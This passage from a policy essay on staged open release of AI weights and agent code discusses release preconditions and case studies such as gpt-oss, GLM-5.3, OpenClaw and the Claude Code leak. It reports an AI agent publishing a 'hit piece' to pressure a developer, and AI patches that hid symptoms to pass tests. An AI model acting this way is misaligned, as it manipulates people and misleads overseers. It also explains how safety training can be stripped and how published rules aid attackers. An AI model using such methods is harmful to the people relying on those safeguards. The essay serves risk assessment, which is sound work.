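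Moonshot also had a strong commercial reason to go ahead. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions within days of the launch because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Once the weights were public, other companies could serve the model on their own machines.

Outsiders did learn something important during the gap from tests of the hosted model, which UK AISI and CAISI published on 23 July, four days before the deadline. K3 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a small company network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, though the network had no active defenders. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out attacks. The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

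Moonshot AI could have postponed the release in response, but it had set a date without naming any result that would make it stop. On 27 July it published the weights, a technical report and three pieces of the software it had used in training. Going ahead may have been the right decision, since the institutes had found K3 well behind the best closed models. But the fuller comparison came too late to influence that decision, because AISI had planned to test K3 on the same basis as other open models only after the weights were public.

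Meta and DeepSeek released the weights of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 on the day they announced each model. DeepSeek also released six smaller models alongside R1, which people with modest computers could run. Only private work beforehand could have changed these releases. Such work can be thorough. OpenAI, for example, tested its gpt-oss models for misuse before announcing and releasing them on the same day in 2025. However, outsiders had no chance to find a problem while the developer could still act on it.

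### GLM-5.3

According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because the model had turned out better at finding security flaws than planned. Z.ai said it wanted to strengthen the model's protections first. It reported a score of 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of writing working attacks, up from 24.4 for the previous version. Z.ai missed its announced release date and published the weights on 28 August.

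*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how Z.ai staged the release. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access and opened its hosted service, and it published the weights after completing its safety evaluations and other preparations. Some of the framework's contributors work at Z.ai, so this is partly the company's own account. Defenders who were not among the vetted partners also got a tool. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.ai launched OpenVuln, which uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws, at the same time as the model.

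*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) cites a researcher at Concordia AI, the safety consultancy that wrote the framework with Z.ai. The researcher said that, to their knowledge, Z.ai was the first Chinese lab to publicly justify a delay in releasing weights on safety grounds. The article also reports that Z.ai had built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks.

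Of these safeguards, only the training comes with the downloaded weights. Anyone running the model privately can leave out the screening and monitoring. Tse and colleagues themselves write that people can undo safety training with a small number of harmful examples, and that an attacker can get the model to produce those examples. So Z.ai's work in those two weeks probably protects its hosted service much better than it protects the public from the downloaded copies.

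Still, this was closer to a real decision than the K3 release. The missed date suggests that Z.ai's next step depended on more than the schedule, although its preparations may have run late. Outsiders can't tell which, because there is no published list of what the evaluations had to show.

### Is staging superfluous?

A sceptic could say that a developer doesn't need to release a model in stages if it tests the model hard enough to uncover any dangerous abilities, leaves a margin for error, and watches for misuse after launch. Stages would then reveal very few further problems. Most new models are also only slightly better than the ones people already have, so there is no large increase in ability to introduce gradually.

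This is a good argument about hosted models, and "staged release" now often means opening a hosted service to a few users before everyone else. The developer can watch what those users do, and can quickly withdraw the service if something goes wrong after it opens to everyone.

The argument is weaker for published source because it depends partly on monitoring, and the developer can't monitor copies that run elsewhere. The developer must therefore rely on testing before release. To take an invented example, if the tests miss one serious problem in ten, and a period of limited access catches half of those, staging reduces the misses to one in 20. A better test might achieve the same reduction for less money, but a developer rarely knows how many problems its tests have missed, and limited access is one way to find out.

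The travel agent has been in hosted use for years. The company's logs already show how customers and thieves treat it, and six more months of logs would add little. But they can't show what a thief would do after reading the permission rules. The company can learn something about that by first giving the rules to a few inspectors, then publishing them before the rest of the harness.

### Tiers of openness

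Another answer to the sceptic, found in recent proposals, is to make the amount of staging depend on the risk. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. If testing clearly places a model in the green zone, the developer can release its weights in full without staging, because the remaining risk is acceptable even if somebody strips out the safeguards. For a yellow-zone model, the developer should release in stages, limit access to vetted researchers or approved users, or host the model while deciding whether to release the weights. The developer should suspend the release of a red-zone model.

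The zone depends on four factors judged together: where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what they could get it to do after retraining, and how well society could cope. Because a developer can't filter or monitor downloaded copies, Tse and colleagues want lower danger thresholds for open weights than for hosted models. They would set the strictest requirements for models ahead of the best closed ones, and much lighter requirements for models well behind.

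Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, describe possible forms of limited access. Credentialed researchers could download a risky model under security rules, as they already do with genetic and health records from dbGaP and the UK Biobank. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox without receiving its weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that these arrangements need money and staff, and that some future models may not be safe to open at any tier. Solaiman is doubtful about restricted downloads because researchers in the same circles share files, but still considers the restriction a useful barrier.

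A sandbox would suit the travel agent well. The company could give testers fake mailboxes, a fake airline and fake money, and let them attack the complete harness on the company's own machines. Testers could take away only what they remembered or copied by hand.

The weak point of all these schemes is who decides the tier. Tse and colleagues ask for an overall judgement and give no formula, so two honest developers could put the same model in different zones. Özcan and colleagues describe a similar case from 2025, when Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as a potentially high risk for helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, while the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 outscored it on general benchmarks. The two models may not have been equally dangerous because, as Özcan and colleagues acknowledge, those benchmarks don't measure the same thing as Anthropic's undisclosed risk tests.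 They still conclude that, without a common standard, one company can freely publish what another considers too dangerous to open.

*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) treats openness as a matter of degree and recommends the Model Openness Framework as the reference standard. The framework grades a release by which components the developer has published and under which licences. These grades would help a little as a common vocabulary for how much is open at each stage, but they don't measure whether the next stage is safe.

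Tse and colleagues make two smaller recommendations for weights that also apply directly to an agent's code. The first is that developers repeat the relevant tests when a system gains new tools or the form of release changes. If the travel company lets its agent hire cars after the inspection, the inspectors need to test it again. They also warn that small risks from successive releases can add up even when each looks acceptable. An architecture diagram, a prompt and a set of permission rules may each be harmless to publish, but a thief with all three can plan a theft from start to finish. Before each stage, the company should ask its inspectors what an attacker could do with everything published so far.

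The company should also decide in advance which findings would stop the release. Suppose it publishes the permission rules in March and plans to publish the full harness in June. If somebody shows in April that an email can trigger a payment without confirmation, the company should hold back the harness until it has fixed the fault and the inspectors have tested the fix.

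## What should be checked before the source is published?

A release precondition is a checkable condition that the developer states in advance and that must hold before the source is published. Without one, a company that promises to publish its source "when it is ready" can't be held to that promise, because only the company decides what "ready" means. For a hosted agent like the travel company's, seven conditions cover most of what could go wrong.

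| Condition | Check | Who can verify it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credentials or personal data in the code or its history | Search every saved version, and cancel any key that was ever in one | An inspector before release, anyone afterwards | The search recognises keys but misses a customer's email in a test file |
| No known serious flaw left unrepaired | AI tools and people search the code, and a person checks each repair | Inspectors who can repeat the attacks | A repair passes the tests and is still wrong |
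| Safety that doesn't depend on secret prompts or rules | Testers attack a copy with the source in front of them | Outside testers | Testers have weeks, thieves have years |
| Safe defaults for permissions, spending and network access | Install a fresh copy, change no settings and see what it can do | Anyone with the code | Users switch off limits that annoy them |
| A build that works elsewhere | An outsider builds and runs the agent from the published files alone | Anyone with the code | The files need a service that only the company has |
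| Rights to every component | List each component's owner and licence | A lawyer with the contracts | Somebody pasted in code without noting its origin |
| People ready to receive reports and ship repairs | Send a realistic report and time the response | Anyone can send one, but only the company sees them all | The company moves the team to other work |

### Published code that few people could run

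DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams built cyber reasoning systems, which are agents that work without human help to look for flaws in software, prove that a flaw is real by triggering it, and write a repair. In the final, the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them (DARPA, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense*, 2025). To enter the final and accept prize money, teams had to agree to publish their systems afterwards under an open-source licence, a condition DARPA (2024) had announced a year earlier.

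The teams kept that promise. Four of the seven finalists published on 8 August 2025, the day DARPA named the winners, and AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* now links to all seven systems. The teams published harnesses that mostly call other firms' models, which is close to what the travel company would publish. The comparison is imperfect because the teams wrote for a contest and had no customers, so they had less reason than a company to write code that would last.

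Seven months later, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, reported that all seven systems were "largely unusable outside their original teams". They had read the code of each one and found three barriers:

- **Infrastructure duplication.** Every team had written its own version of the same supporting services, such as the code that tracks spending on AI models and the environment that tests repairs. When a model provider changes its interface, each team has to update its own version.
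- **Cloud lock-in.** The competition gave teams machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and the organisers shut that environment down after the final. The published code still expected it. Atlantis, the winning system, needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 TiB of storage, and called on Azure for more machines as it ran.
- **Monolithic design.** Nobody could take one team's flaw finder and join it to another team's repair tool without rewriting one of them inside the other.

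The claim about "all seven" systems was slightly too strong. By the same paper's count, three teams had since released versions that run on one machine, and a fourth had written a guide to local use. In the version they presented at a conference in August, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) make the claim about "the majority" of the systems.

The researchers, several of whom had worked on Atlantis, then moved three of its flaw-finding parts to OSS-CRS, a free framework that provides the shared services on an ordinary machine. They wrote new configuration files, replaced the calls to the competition's scoring service and changed how each part builds the software it examines. They dropped some secondary components but barely changed the main search methods. One part took about a day of one person's work, another about three days, and the last more than four. The methods worked without the cloud.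 On a single machine with 32 processor cores, with at most 24 hours and $50 of model use per project, Atlantis found ten previously unknown bugs in eight open-source projects, three of them of high severity. The August version gives a lower count of seven bugs in six projects, one of them of high severity.

Eight or so days is very little work for a system that took two years of effort. But those days don't include writing the framework, and someone new to the system would have needed much longer just to learn which of the 20 machines mattered. A developer should therefore test the build before publishing, while the people who understand the system still work on it.

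The test should also include unfamiliar inputs, because hidden assumptions can survive a long time in a system that only its makers use. Team Atlanta, which built Atlantis, discovered in its last integration test that the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in front of project names, and that this could have broken the whole system because of a string-matching bug. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), who studied all seven finalists in *SoK*, think a single challenge needing about a terabyte of disk space is probably why the second- and third-placed systems almost stopped scoring about halfway through the final.

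The travel company can do this cheaply by hiring a programmer who has never worked there, giving them a new laptop and the files it plans to publish, and asking them to complete a booking with a fake airline. If the harness looks for the company's customer database when it starts, the programmer will find out within the hour. They should then try an airline and a currency that the company doesn't use.

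### Three years of saved versions

By the made-up figures used earlier, the travel company has 156 unpublishable items in the current and old versions of its code. Search programs can find many of the credentials, because keys tend to have recognisable formats. To make any missed keys useless, the company can cancel every key it has ever issued to the agent. It can then create new ones outside the code and check that the agent still works.

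Test files may contain customers' emails, which can't be made private again once they are published. A search program may miss them because they look like any other text, so the company should have a person read the test files or replace them all with new ones about invented customers. If it replaces them, it also has to remove the old files from the saved versions of the source or publish without the history.

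*Don't Open-Source Nyx Yet* (2026), an unsigned brief about a privately run coding agent, allows four to eight weeks for separating the part worth publishing from credentials, the owner's task records and code for other private projects. This is a single estimate for a project with one operator, so a company with three years of code and several developers might need longer.

### Repairs that pass the tests

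Requiring that every known serious flaw be repaired before publication is better than requiring that there be no flaws, which no company can achieve or check. But it leaves open how hard anyone has looked for flaws and whether the repairs work.

A company can roughly estimate how many serious flaws remain by having two reviewers search separately. Suppose an AI tool finds 20 serious flaws in the travel agent, a human auditor finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The tool found 10 of the auditor's 15, or two-thirds. If it found two-thirds of all the flaws, there are 30 in total. The two reviewers have found 25 between them, so about five remain. The real number is probably higher, because some flaws are easy for both reviewers to find and others are hard for both. Still, the company learns more from the overlap than from either list alone, and an overlap of only two would have been a clear sign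 to keep looking.

There is good evidence that a person has to check AI-generated repairs. Diecks (2026), in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, reports that the OSS-CRS team reviewed 630 AI-generated patches by hand and found 20–40% of them wrong, although all had passed every automatic check. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code 63 of the competition's planted flaws. Its repairs for 53 passed the automatic checks, but two experts judged 20 of those repairs incorrect. The tools in that experiment date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

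Some of the wrong repairs only hid the symptom. For example, an agent would stop an endless loop by limiting the number of rounds, without fixing the cause. Others stopped the crash but changed what the program did, or introduced a new bug. The finalists' systems with the most accurate repairs tended to test each repair with several inputs that had triggered the bug, search the repaired program again for bugs, or have a model criticise the repair. Even so, about 16% of Atlantis's repairs were wrong.

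The travel agent could easily get a repair of this kind. Suppose it sometimes pays a hotel twice when the bank is slow to reply, and an AI tool fixes this by blocking any second payment to the same hotel on the same day. The test for double payment now passes, but a family that books two rooms separately gets only one. A person who knew the business would have spotted the problem quickly.

All this evidence comes from ordinary software written in C and Java, and it applies to the harness code. A change to the system prompt is harder to judge because there may be no crash to reproduce, so the inspectors have to run the same attack many times before and after the change.

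### Attackers who have read the rules

The travel company can test whether its AI system's safety depends on secrecy by giving two groups of testers the same fake mailboxes and fake money, but showing only one group the source. Suppose the group without the source gets a forbidden payment through in 2 of 500 attempts, and the group with it succeeds in 40 of 500. Then secrecy was preventing most of the forbidden payments, and publishing the source would end that protection.

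The company should then find out what the successful testers had read. If they copied the wording of the system prompt, the limit they got past was probably only an instruction to the model, and the company can move it into the permission rules. The testers should receive exactly what the company plans to publish, so they shouldn't see the amount that triggers the fraud check if it will stay in a private file.

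A pass can soon go out of date, because the company rents its model and a new version from the supplier may respond differently to the same malicious email. The company should therefore record the model and code versions with the result, and repeat the test if either changes before publication.

### Safe on a stranger's computer

The settings that suit the travel company aren't necessarily safe for anyone else. Its agent can pay up to €600 without approval because the company also has a fraud check, a contract with the bank and staff who watch the logs. A stranger who installs the published harness has none of these safeguards.

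OSS-CRS has limits that the travel company could copy. Without them, Chin and colleagues write, a single run of a cyber reasoning system can cost more than $1,000 an hour in model use. The framework gives each system its own key and a budget in dollars. A program between the system and the model tracks the cost and refuses further requests once the budget is spent. Each system also gets a fixed share of processor time and memory, and a separate network so that it can't contact the others directly. Chin and colleagues introduced these limits mainly to control costs and to stop the systems interfering with one another, but similar limits would also contain a hijacked agent.

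A newly installed copy of the travel agent could start with permission to search but not to pay. The person installing it would have to enter a spending limit before the first payment, and the agent would be able to contact only the model and a short list of travel sites. To check this, a tester installs the agent with its default settings and asks it to buy a flight, send a file to an unlisted address and keep working until the model budget runs out, all of which should fail.

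Defaults can also be too strict. If the agent asks for confirmation before each search, many users will look for the setting that turns off all confirmations, including those for payments.

### Who answers the reports?

A published harness will attract reports of flaws, especially if the company opens three years of private work at once. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) gives an idea of how fast reports can arrive now that AI helps to find flaws. In the project, engineers from Trail of Bits, a security company, and OpenAI's models worked with open-source maintainers. In the first week they produced 64 proposed changes and 51 reports across 19 projects, a combined average of about six per project, not counting those still private.

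Suppose the travel company also gets six reports in its first week. Each takes an engineer a day to check, and half are real and take another day to repair. That is nine days of work in a five-day week, so one engineer would fall behind and two could just finish it. If strangers send 20 reports, most of them wrong, even two engineers will spend the whole week checking and repair very little. Chin and colleagues mention that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its reward scheme for bug reports after unconfirmed AI-written ones overwhelmed the reviewers.

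The company can test its response by asking an outsider to report a realistic flaw late on a Friday, without warning the engineers. This measures readiness only on that day. In the May 2026 slides *OSS-CRS*, Chin (2026) described the published competition systems as "largely unmaintained". Two had been archived, three showed no activity, and only two were still active. Georgia Tech (2026) quotes Chin as saying that open-source projects had found the systems hard to use partly because of incompatible infrastructure and a lack of long-term maintenance. The travel company's condition should therefore cover a set period, for example by requiring two named engineers for the first year.

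### What the travel company really has to wait for

Most of these conditions could have been met on the first day of work, when there was hardly any code. The times in this table are invented.

| Condition | Possible on day one? | What the travel company still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| No credentials or personal data | Yes | Six weeks of cleaning |
| Known serious flaws repaired | Only for the code that existed then | A two-month audit, then a month of repairs and retests |
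| No reliance on secrecy | Yes | Two weeks to move limits out of the prompt, then tests during the audit |
| Safe defaults | Yes | One week |
| A build that works elsewhere | Yes | Two weeks |
| Rights to every component | Yes, if the company had chosen its suppliers with this in mind | Ask the supplier of the booking library, and replace the library if no answer comes within two months |
| People ready for reports | An address for reports, yes | Name two engineers before the release |

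The company has to wait for others only for the audit and the supplier's answer. It can do the rest in the meantime, so the whole list takes about three months, provided the inspectors recheck anything that changes while they are working. A company that had followed Fogel's advice from the start would already have done most of the work.

A confidentiality agreement can also delay publication, and it is less obvious than an unlicensed library. For example, an airline may have shared the technical details of its booking service under such an agreement, and the travel agent's tool definitions may repeat them. If the airline refuses permission to publish them, the company can leave out that connection and include the fake airline service it uses in tests, so that the published harness still runs.

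### Extra tests for weights

The travel company rents its model, but a developer that plans to publish its own model's weights has to consider what other people could turn the model into. OpenAI considered this in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. ActuIA reports that the company announced the plan in March and postponed the release in June, citing a technical breakthrough. On 11 July, about a week before the new launch date, Sam Altman postponed it again for more safety tests. Gizmodo (2025) quotes his explanation that once the weights are out, "they can't be pulled back". He gave no new date, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI published the weights on 5 August.

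The main test is to try to make the model as dangerous as possible, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did with the larger gpt-oss model in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with expert staff, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain a published model but couldn't build one from scratch.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology and cybersecurity. In biology, it could browse the web, and it practised answering specialist questions and finding errors that another model had inserted into laboratory protocols. In cybersecurity, it practised on hacking puzzles in a programming environment.

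Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety framework at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It also did worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols, and worse than o3 in cybersecurity. It was generally better at biology than the open-weight models already available, but often by a small margin. The comparison probably exaggerates that margin, because the researchers didn't retrain the other open models. OpenAI reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model didn't reach High in either field.

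The design is more useful than the result, which applies to one model in mid-2025. A developer that tests only the version it will publish learns how often that version refuses. Anyone with enough skill and money can remove the refusals, so the developer needs to know what the model can do without them.

METR (2025), an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six urgent ones. But the review had limits that matter for any release precondition. OpenAI accepted only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 working days. METR worked from a draft paper, a description of the training data and records of tests on another model, and a confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI approval over what METR published. METR also asked for clear criteria for the High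 level. OpenAI answered that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but didn't share them, so outsiders could examine how OpenAI had run the test but couldn't check whether the model had passed.

In their framework for open weights, Tse and colleagues say developers must test what deliberately harmful retraining can do to a model before releasing any frontier weights. They want auditors to have full access to the weights and the model's internal workings, which METR didn't have. They say the tests should also cover other changes, such as editing the weights directly, compressing the model or merging it with another. They count low-skilled attackers as a risk too, because one expert team can remove the safeguards and republish the model for everyone else. Finally, the developer should compare the altered model with what people can already get elsewhere, because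 a release adds little risk if it offers nothing new.

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer should also check whether dangerous material was filtered out of the training data, since this can't be done after training. Tse and colleagues consider such filtering one of the most durable defences, because nobody can recover knowledge that a model never had. Partial filtering may not work. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half, and Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on the model's biological knowledge, presumably because the remaining half was enough to learn from.

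One part of this, testing the altered version, also applies to an agent's code. Anyone can delete the payment checks from a copy of the travel agent, but that copy can spend only from accounts its new owner has connected. Deleting the safeguards from a cyber reasoning system could be much worse. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that others could adapt the designs to generate attacks automatically, but think the benefit to defenders is greater.

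### Can a checklist become an excuse?

A company that didn't want to publish could adopt all seven conditions and keep delaying, because there would always be another flaw to repair and outsiders couldn't tell how hard it was trying. Each added condition also makes delay more likely, even for an honest company. If each condition has a 90% chance of being met on the planned release date, independently of the others, the chance that all are met is 48% for seven conditions (0.9⁷) and 12% for twenty.

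The objection is right about open-ended lists, but the travel company can write a better one. It can fix the list when it announces the date, so that nobody adds an eighth condition the week before. It can also give each condition a finite standard, such as no known serious flaw that is more than 30 days old, and decide which failures should stop the release. Missing rights to the booking library are a reason to withhold only that library. A build that fails on other people's machines is a nuisance but shouldn't delay the release. The competition systems were useful even to people who couldn't run them, since Zhang and colleagues drew on all seven codebases for their comparison.

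That leaves five conditions that can stop the release of the whole harness. By the same arithmetic, all five hold 59% of the time, so the company also needs a rule for when one fails. If an inspector finds a serious flaw just before the release date, the company could publish the finding without the details of the attack, set a new date no more than 60 days away, and release every part that the flaw doesn't affect. Someone independent would still have to decide whether the repair is good enough. If the company postponed again, it would have to name the condition that had failed.

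## What changes when the system acts on its own?

A chatbot usually does harm only when a person acts on what it wrote. Staufer and colleagues point out that an agent can do harm directly because it carries out the action itself. If the travel agent misreads an email, it may pay the wrong hotel before anybody checks. This makes a careless release more dangerous but also gives more people a reason to want to see the source.

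### Why an agent might need a longer wait

Those who favor waiting make four claims about a published agent: it can act and is not only text, anyone can run it with the limits removed, nobody can recall or monitor the copies, and its faults lead to faulty actions. How true these claims are depends on what the developer releases.

A downloaded harness can't act until somebody connects a model and accounts to it, but people sometimes do this quickly. OpenClaw, which Peter Steinberger began as a weekend project in November 2025, is a personal assistant that runs on users' own devices and takes instructions through their existing messaging apps. SecurityWeek's *OpenClaw Security Issues Continue as SecureClaw Open Source Tool Debuts* (2026) reports that the scanning company Censys had found 21,639 copies exposed to the public internet by 31 January 2026. If a developer publishes its own model's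 weights with the harness, a downloader has much less left to find.

Anyone with an AI system's source code can remove its limits. In a post on the OpenClaw website, Steinberger describes a study in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. The researchers had disabled the guardrails, given the agents broad access to the computer and used no sandbox. Steinberger objects that they wrote up the failures as if ordinary users would get the same set-up. His objection may well be fair, but nobody could have stopped the researchers from changing the default settings.

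Once an agent's source is released, nobody can recall the copies, but someone can often monitor them. If a stranger's copy of a travel company's agent calls a hosted model, the company can't control that copy, but the model's supplier receives every prompt and can close the account. No supplier can do this for a copy that runs on downloaded weights, though running a strong model privately is still expensive.

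The claim about faults matters most, but it also applies before publication, because the hosted travel agent already acts on its faults. Publishing the source makes it easier for thieves to search for those faults and allows copies that may go unrepaired.

### How much of the ability is in the harness?

Withholding a harness keeps an ability from other people only if they couldn't get it from the model alone, or by using the model with a harness of their own. Newer models need less help from a harness to fix programming faults. Gertler and colleagues cite tests on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults, in which GPT-4, an older model, solved 2.7% with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a minimal harness with an elaborate one, OpenHands, on similar faults. OpenHands added 13.6 percentage points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but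 only 5.5 with a stronger model.

Several 2026 comparisons also suggest that an agent's score depends more on the model than on the harness. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents, tested twelve models in the same harness, OpenClaw, and found a spread of 16.8 points between the best and the worst. GPT-5.5's score varied by only 4.9 points across five harnesses, and Claude Opus 4.7's by 7.2 across three. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports differences of 0 to 8 points between harnesses.

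METR (2026) tested whether two commercial harnesses, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, gave models a longer time horizon than its own harnesses did. The time horizon is roughly the length of task, measured by how many hours it takes a skilled person, that an AI can complete half the time. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat a very simple loop in 50.7% of resampled results, so neither was clearly better. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's general-purpose harness in only 14.5%. METR adds that people normally use both products interactively and check the work, whereas in these tests the agents worked alone.

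But averages hide some bad matches between models and harnesses. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that Claude beat GPT in OpenHands on a benchmark of command-line tasks but lost to it in three other harnesses, by as much as 30 points on the paper's scale. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also found that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models. On more open-ended jobs, such as writing a whole program, Hu and colleagues found that it was the stronger models that could benefit from a complex harness. A company with a well-matched harness may therefore have a real advantage over one that picks a harness at random.

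That advantage may not last long, because outsiders can rebuild much of it. Hu and colleagues started with a minimal harness and added simple versions of five components found in commercial products: file tools, a way to shorten long histories, a task list, specialised helper agents and instructions that load when needed. These additions raised two models' scores on the program-writing test by 7.4 and 6.2 points, most of the gain from a full commercial-style harness. The file tools and the helper agents designed for the task helped most consistently, while shortening the history sometimes made results worse.

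These are all tests of coding or general computer work, so they are weak evidence about an agent built for one dangerous job. In an older test that Gertler and colleagues cite, GPT-4o solved 21.5% of hard tasks in a harness made for those tasks and 6.7% in a general one. A harness for breaking into networks might contain methods that took specialists years to work out, much as the AI Cyber Challenge systems did for defence. It could also make attacks cheaper without making new ones possible. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that one harness could use up to 40 times as many tokens, the units of text that model suppliers charge for, as another per solved task. If an attack cost €80 in a wasteful harness and €2 in an efficient one, many more people could afford to try it.

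For an ordinary agent, withholding the harness mostly protects the company's business and hides flaws specific to that harness. But in the preliminary OpenAI result mentioned at the start, models broke into outside systems far less often under the production harness and prompt. A developer that published the weights without that harness might therefore release most of the system's ability with few of its safeguards.

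### OpenClaw's first months

OpenClaw was open from the start and grew unexpectedly fast. By 26 August 2026 it had about 388,000 stars and 81,000 copies on GitHub, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026). Its maintainers had only a couple of months to make early mistakes before many people depended on it.

Researchers soon found serious flaws in OpenClaw. One let an attacker run commands on a user's computer after a single click. SecurityWeek reports that the project released a fix on 29 January, three days before the researchers published the flaw. Researchers then found that the fix was incomplete, and the next version corrected it. By mid-February, every known flaw had a fix, but a huge number of people were still running older versions, which attackers were still exploiting.

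Between 10 January and 30 April the project received 1,309 security reports, by Steinberger's count, or about 12 a day. The maintainers published 535 of them as real and closed 746 as invalid. Reports marked critical were the least reliable, with 95 of 109 invalid. OpenClaw relied mostly on volunteers with other jobs. If each report took a day to check and each real flaw took another day to repair, as in the earlier travel company example, the work would have kept about 23 engineers busy full time.

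The maintainers coped partly by writing down what counted as a flaw. Many people had reported it as a flaw that the agent runs commands, although it is designed to do so. A public security policy now defines whom the agent should trust, so maintainers can reject such reports quickly. Steinberger designed OpenClaw for one trusted person per agent, and anyone who shares an agent with strangers also gives them its access to tools. The project moved many features out of the core program into plugins, took passwords out of prompts and logs, and began testing the agent on every proposed change. Some of these changes removed features for ordinary users, and GitHub reports that tighter restrictions drew complaints.

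They also had a lot of help. Nvidia contributed engineers, Tencent added full-time maintainers, and OpenAI, which Steinberger had joined in February, gave the project access to its models and a tool for finding flaws.

Steinberger concludes that OpenClaw became safer so quickly because it was open. The security newsletter tl;dr sec guessed that the rush of outside researchers had made tens or hundreds of thousands of people safer. They're probably right that the flaws would have taken longer to find in private code. But we can't conclude from the record that users were safer overall, because many were running the agent while those flaws were still there. stack.watch, which tracks published vulnerabilities, lists 638 for OpenClaw in 2026, with an average severity of 6.8 out of 10. The count could be high because the program is unusually unsafe or because people have searched it unusually thoroughly.

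Some of OpenClaw's problems had little to do with its source being public. Attackers uploaded malicious add-ons to its official marketplace, and a closed agent with an open marketplace could have had the same problem.

A two-month audit before release would probably have caught some of OpenClaw's worst flaws, but nobody was going to pay to audit one person's weekend project, and the companies that later helped had no reason to do so before it was popular. The travel company already has customers and engineers, so it can arrange an audit before it releases the source.

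### When Claude Code's source got out

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic exposed Claude Code's source without having chosen a release date. It uploaded version 2.1.88 of the program to npm, a service developers use to share software, with a file that should have stayed private. According to *Inside Claude Code*, the file made it possible to turn the scrambled program back into readable source. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that people were copying and analyzing the code on GitHub within hours.

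*Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the leak exposed around 500,000 lines of code in roughly 1,900 files. It did not include the weights of any Claude model. Anthropic said that a packaging mistake caused the leak and that no sensitive customer data or credentials were exposed. If so, the code already met one of the preconditions for publication, which many private projects would not. But readers found switches for dozens of features that Anthropic had built but not yet launched, so competitors learned some of its plans. A security researcher told Nolan that details of Anthropic's internal systems might help skilled attackers get around its safeguards.

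Anthropic removed the package, but people had already made more than 40,000 copies on GitHub. PCMag's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* reports that GitHub initially processed Anthropic's copyright takedown notices against a network of about 8,100 repositories. Anthropic later cut the request to one repository and 96 copies. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* describes how a Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, had meanwhile used OpenAI's Codex to rewrite the core of the harness in another programming language and published the result. The rewrite took hours, and it is harder to say whether it infringes copyright than whether a direct copy does.

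The Claude Code leak is weak evidence about the danger of publishing an agent's source, because Claude Code runs on its users' computers and its code was never as well hidden as the travel agent's server code. Researchers had also found flaws in the product while its source was private. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that Check Point Research disclosed several a month before the leak.

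It was also the second leak. Nolan reports that an early version of Claude Code exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025. Two accidents are too few to calculate a rate, but they give any company with a private harness good reason to apply Kerckhoffs's test and ask what would still be safe if the code leaked.

### People who never chose the agent

The argument for publishing starts with the people an agent acts on, many of whom aren't its customers. A hotel may receive a cancellation from an AI travel agent without having agreed to deal with an AI. In February 2026 the software developer Scott Shambaugh wrote that an AI agent had published a "hit piece" about him to try to make him accept its changes to an open-source project (Free Malaysia Today, 2026). Someone in that position would reasonably want to know what the agent's owner had told it to do and what it was allowed to do.

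Published source can show, for instance, whether a limit is built into the computer system or depends on another software check. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex relied mainly on the operating system to block forbidden actions, while Claude Code relied on several layers of review. That difference would help someone decide how far to trust either one. But the source of a harness is the same for every user, so Shambaugh couldn't have learned from it who was running the agent or what instructions that person had added. He would have needed the log and the owner's configuration, which are often private for good reasons.

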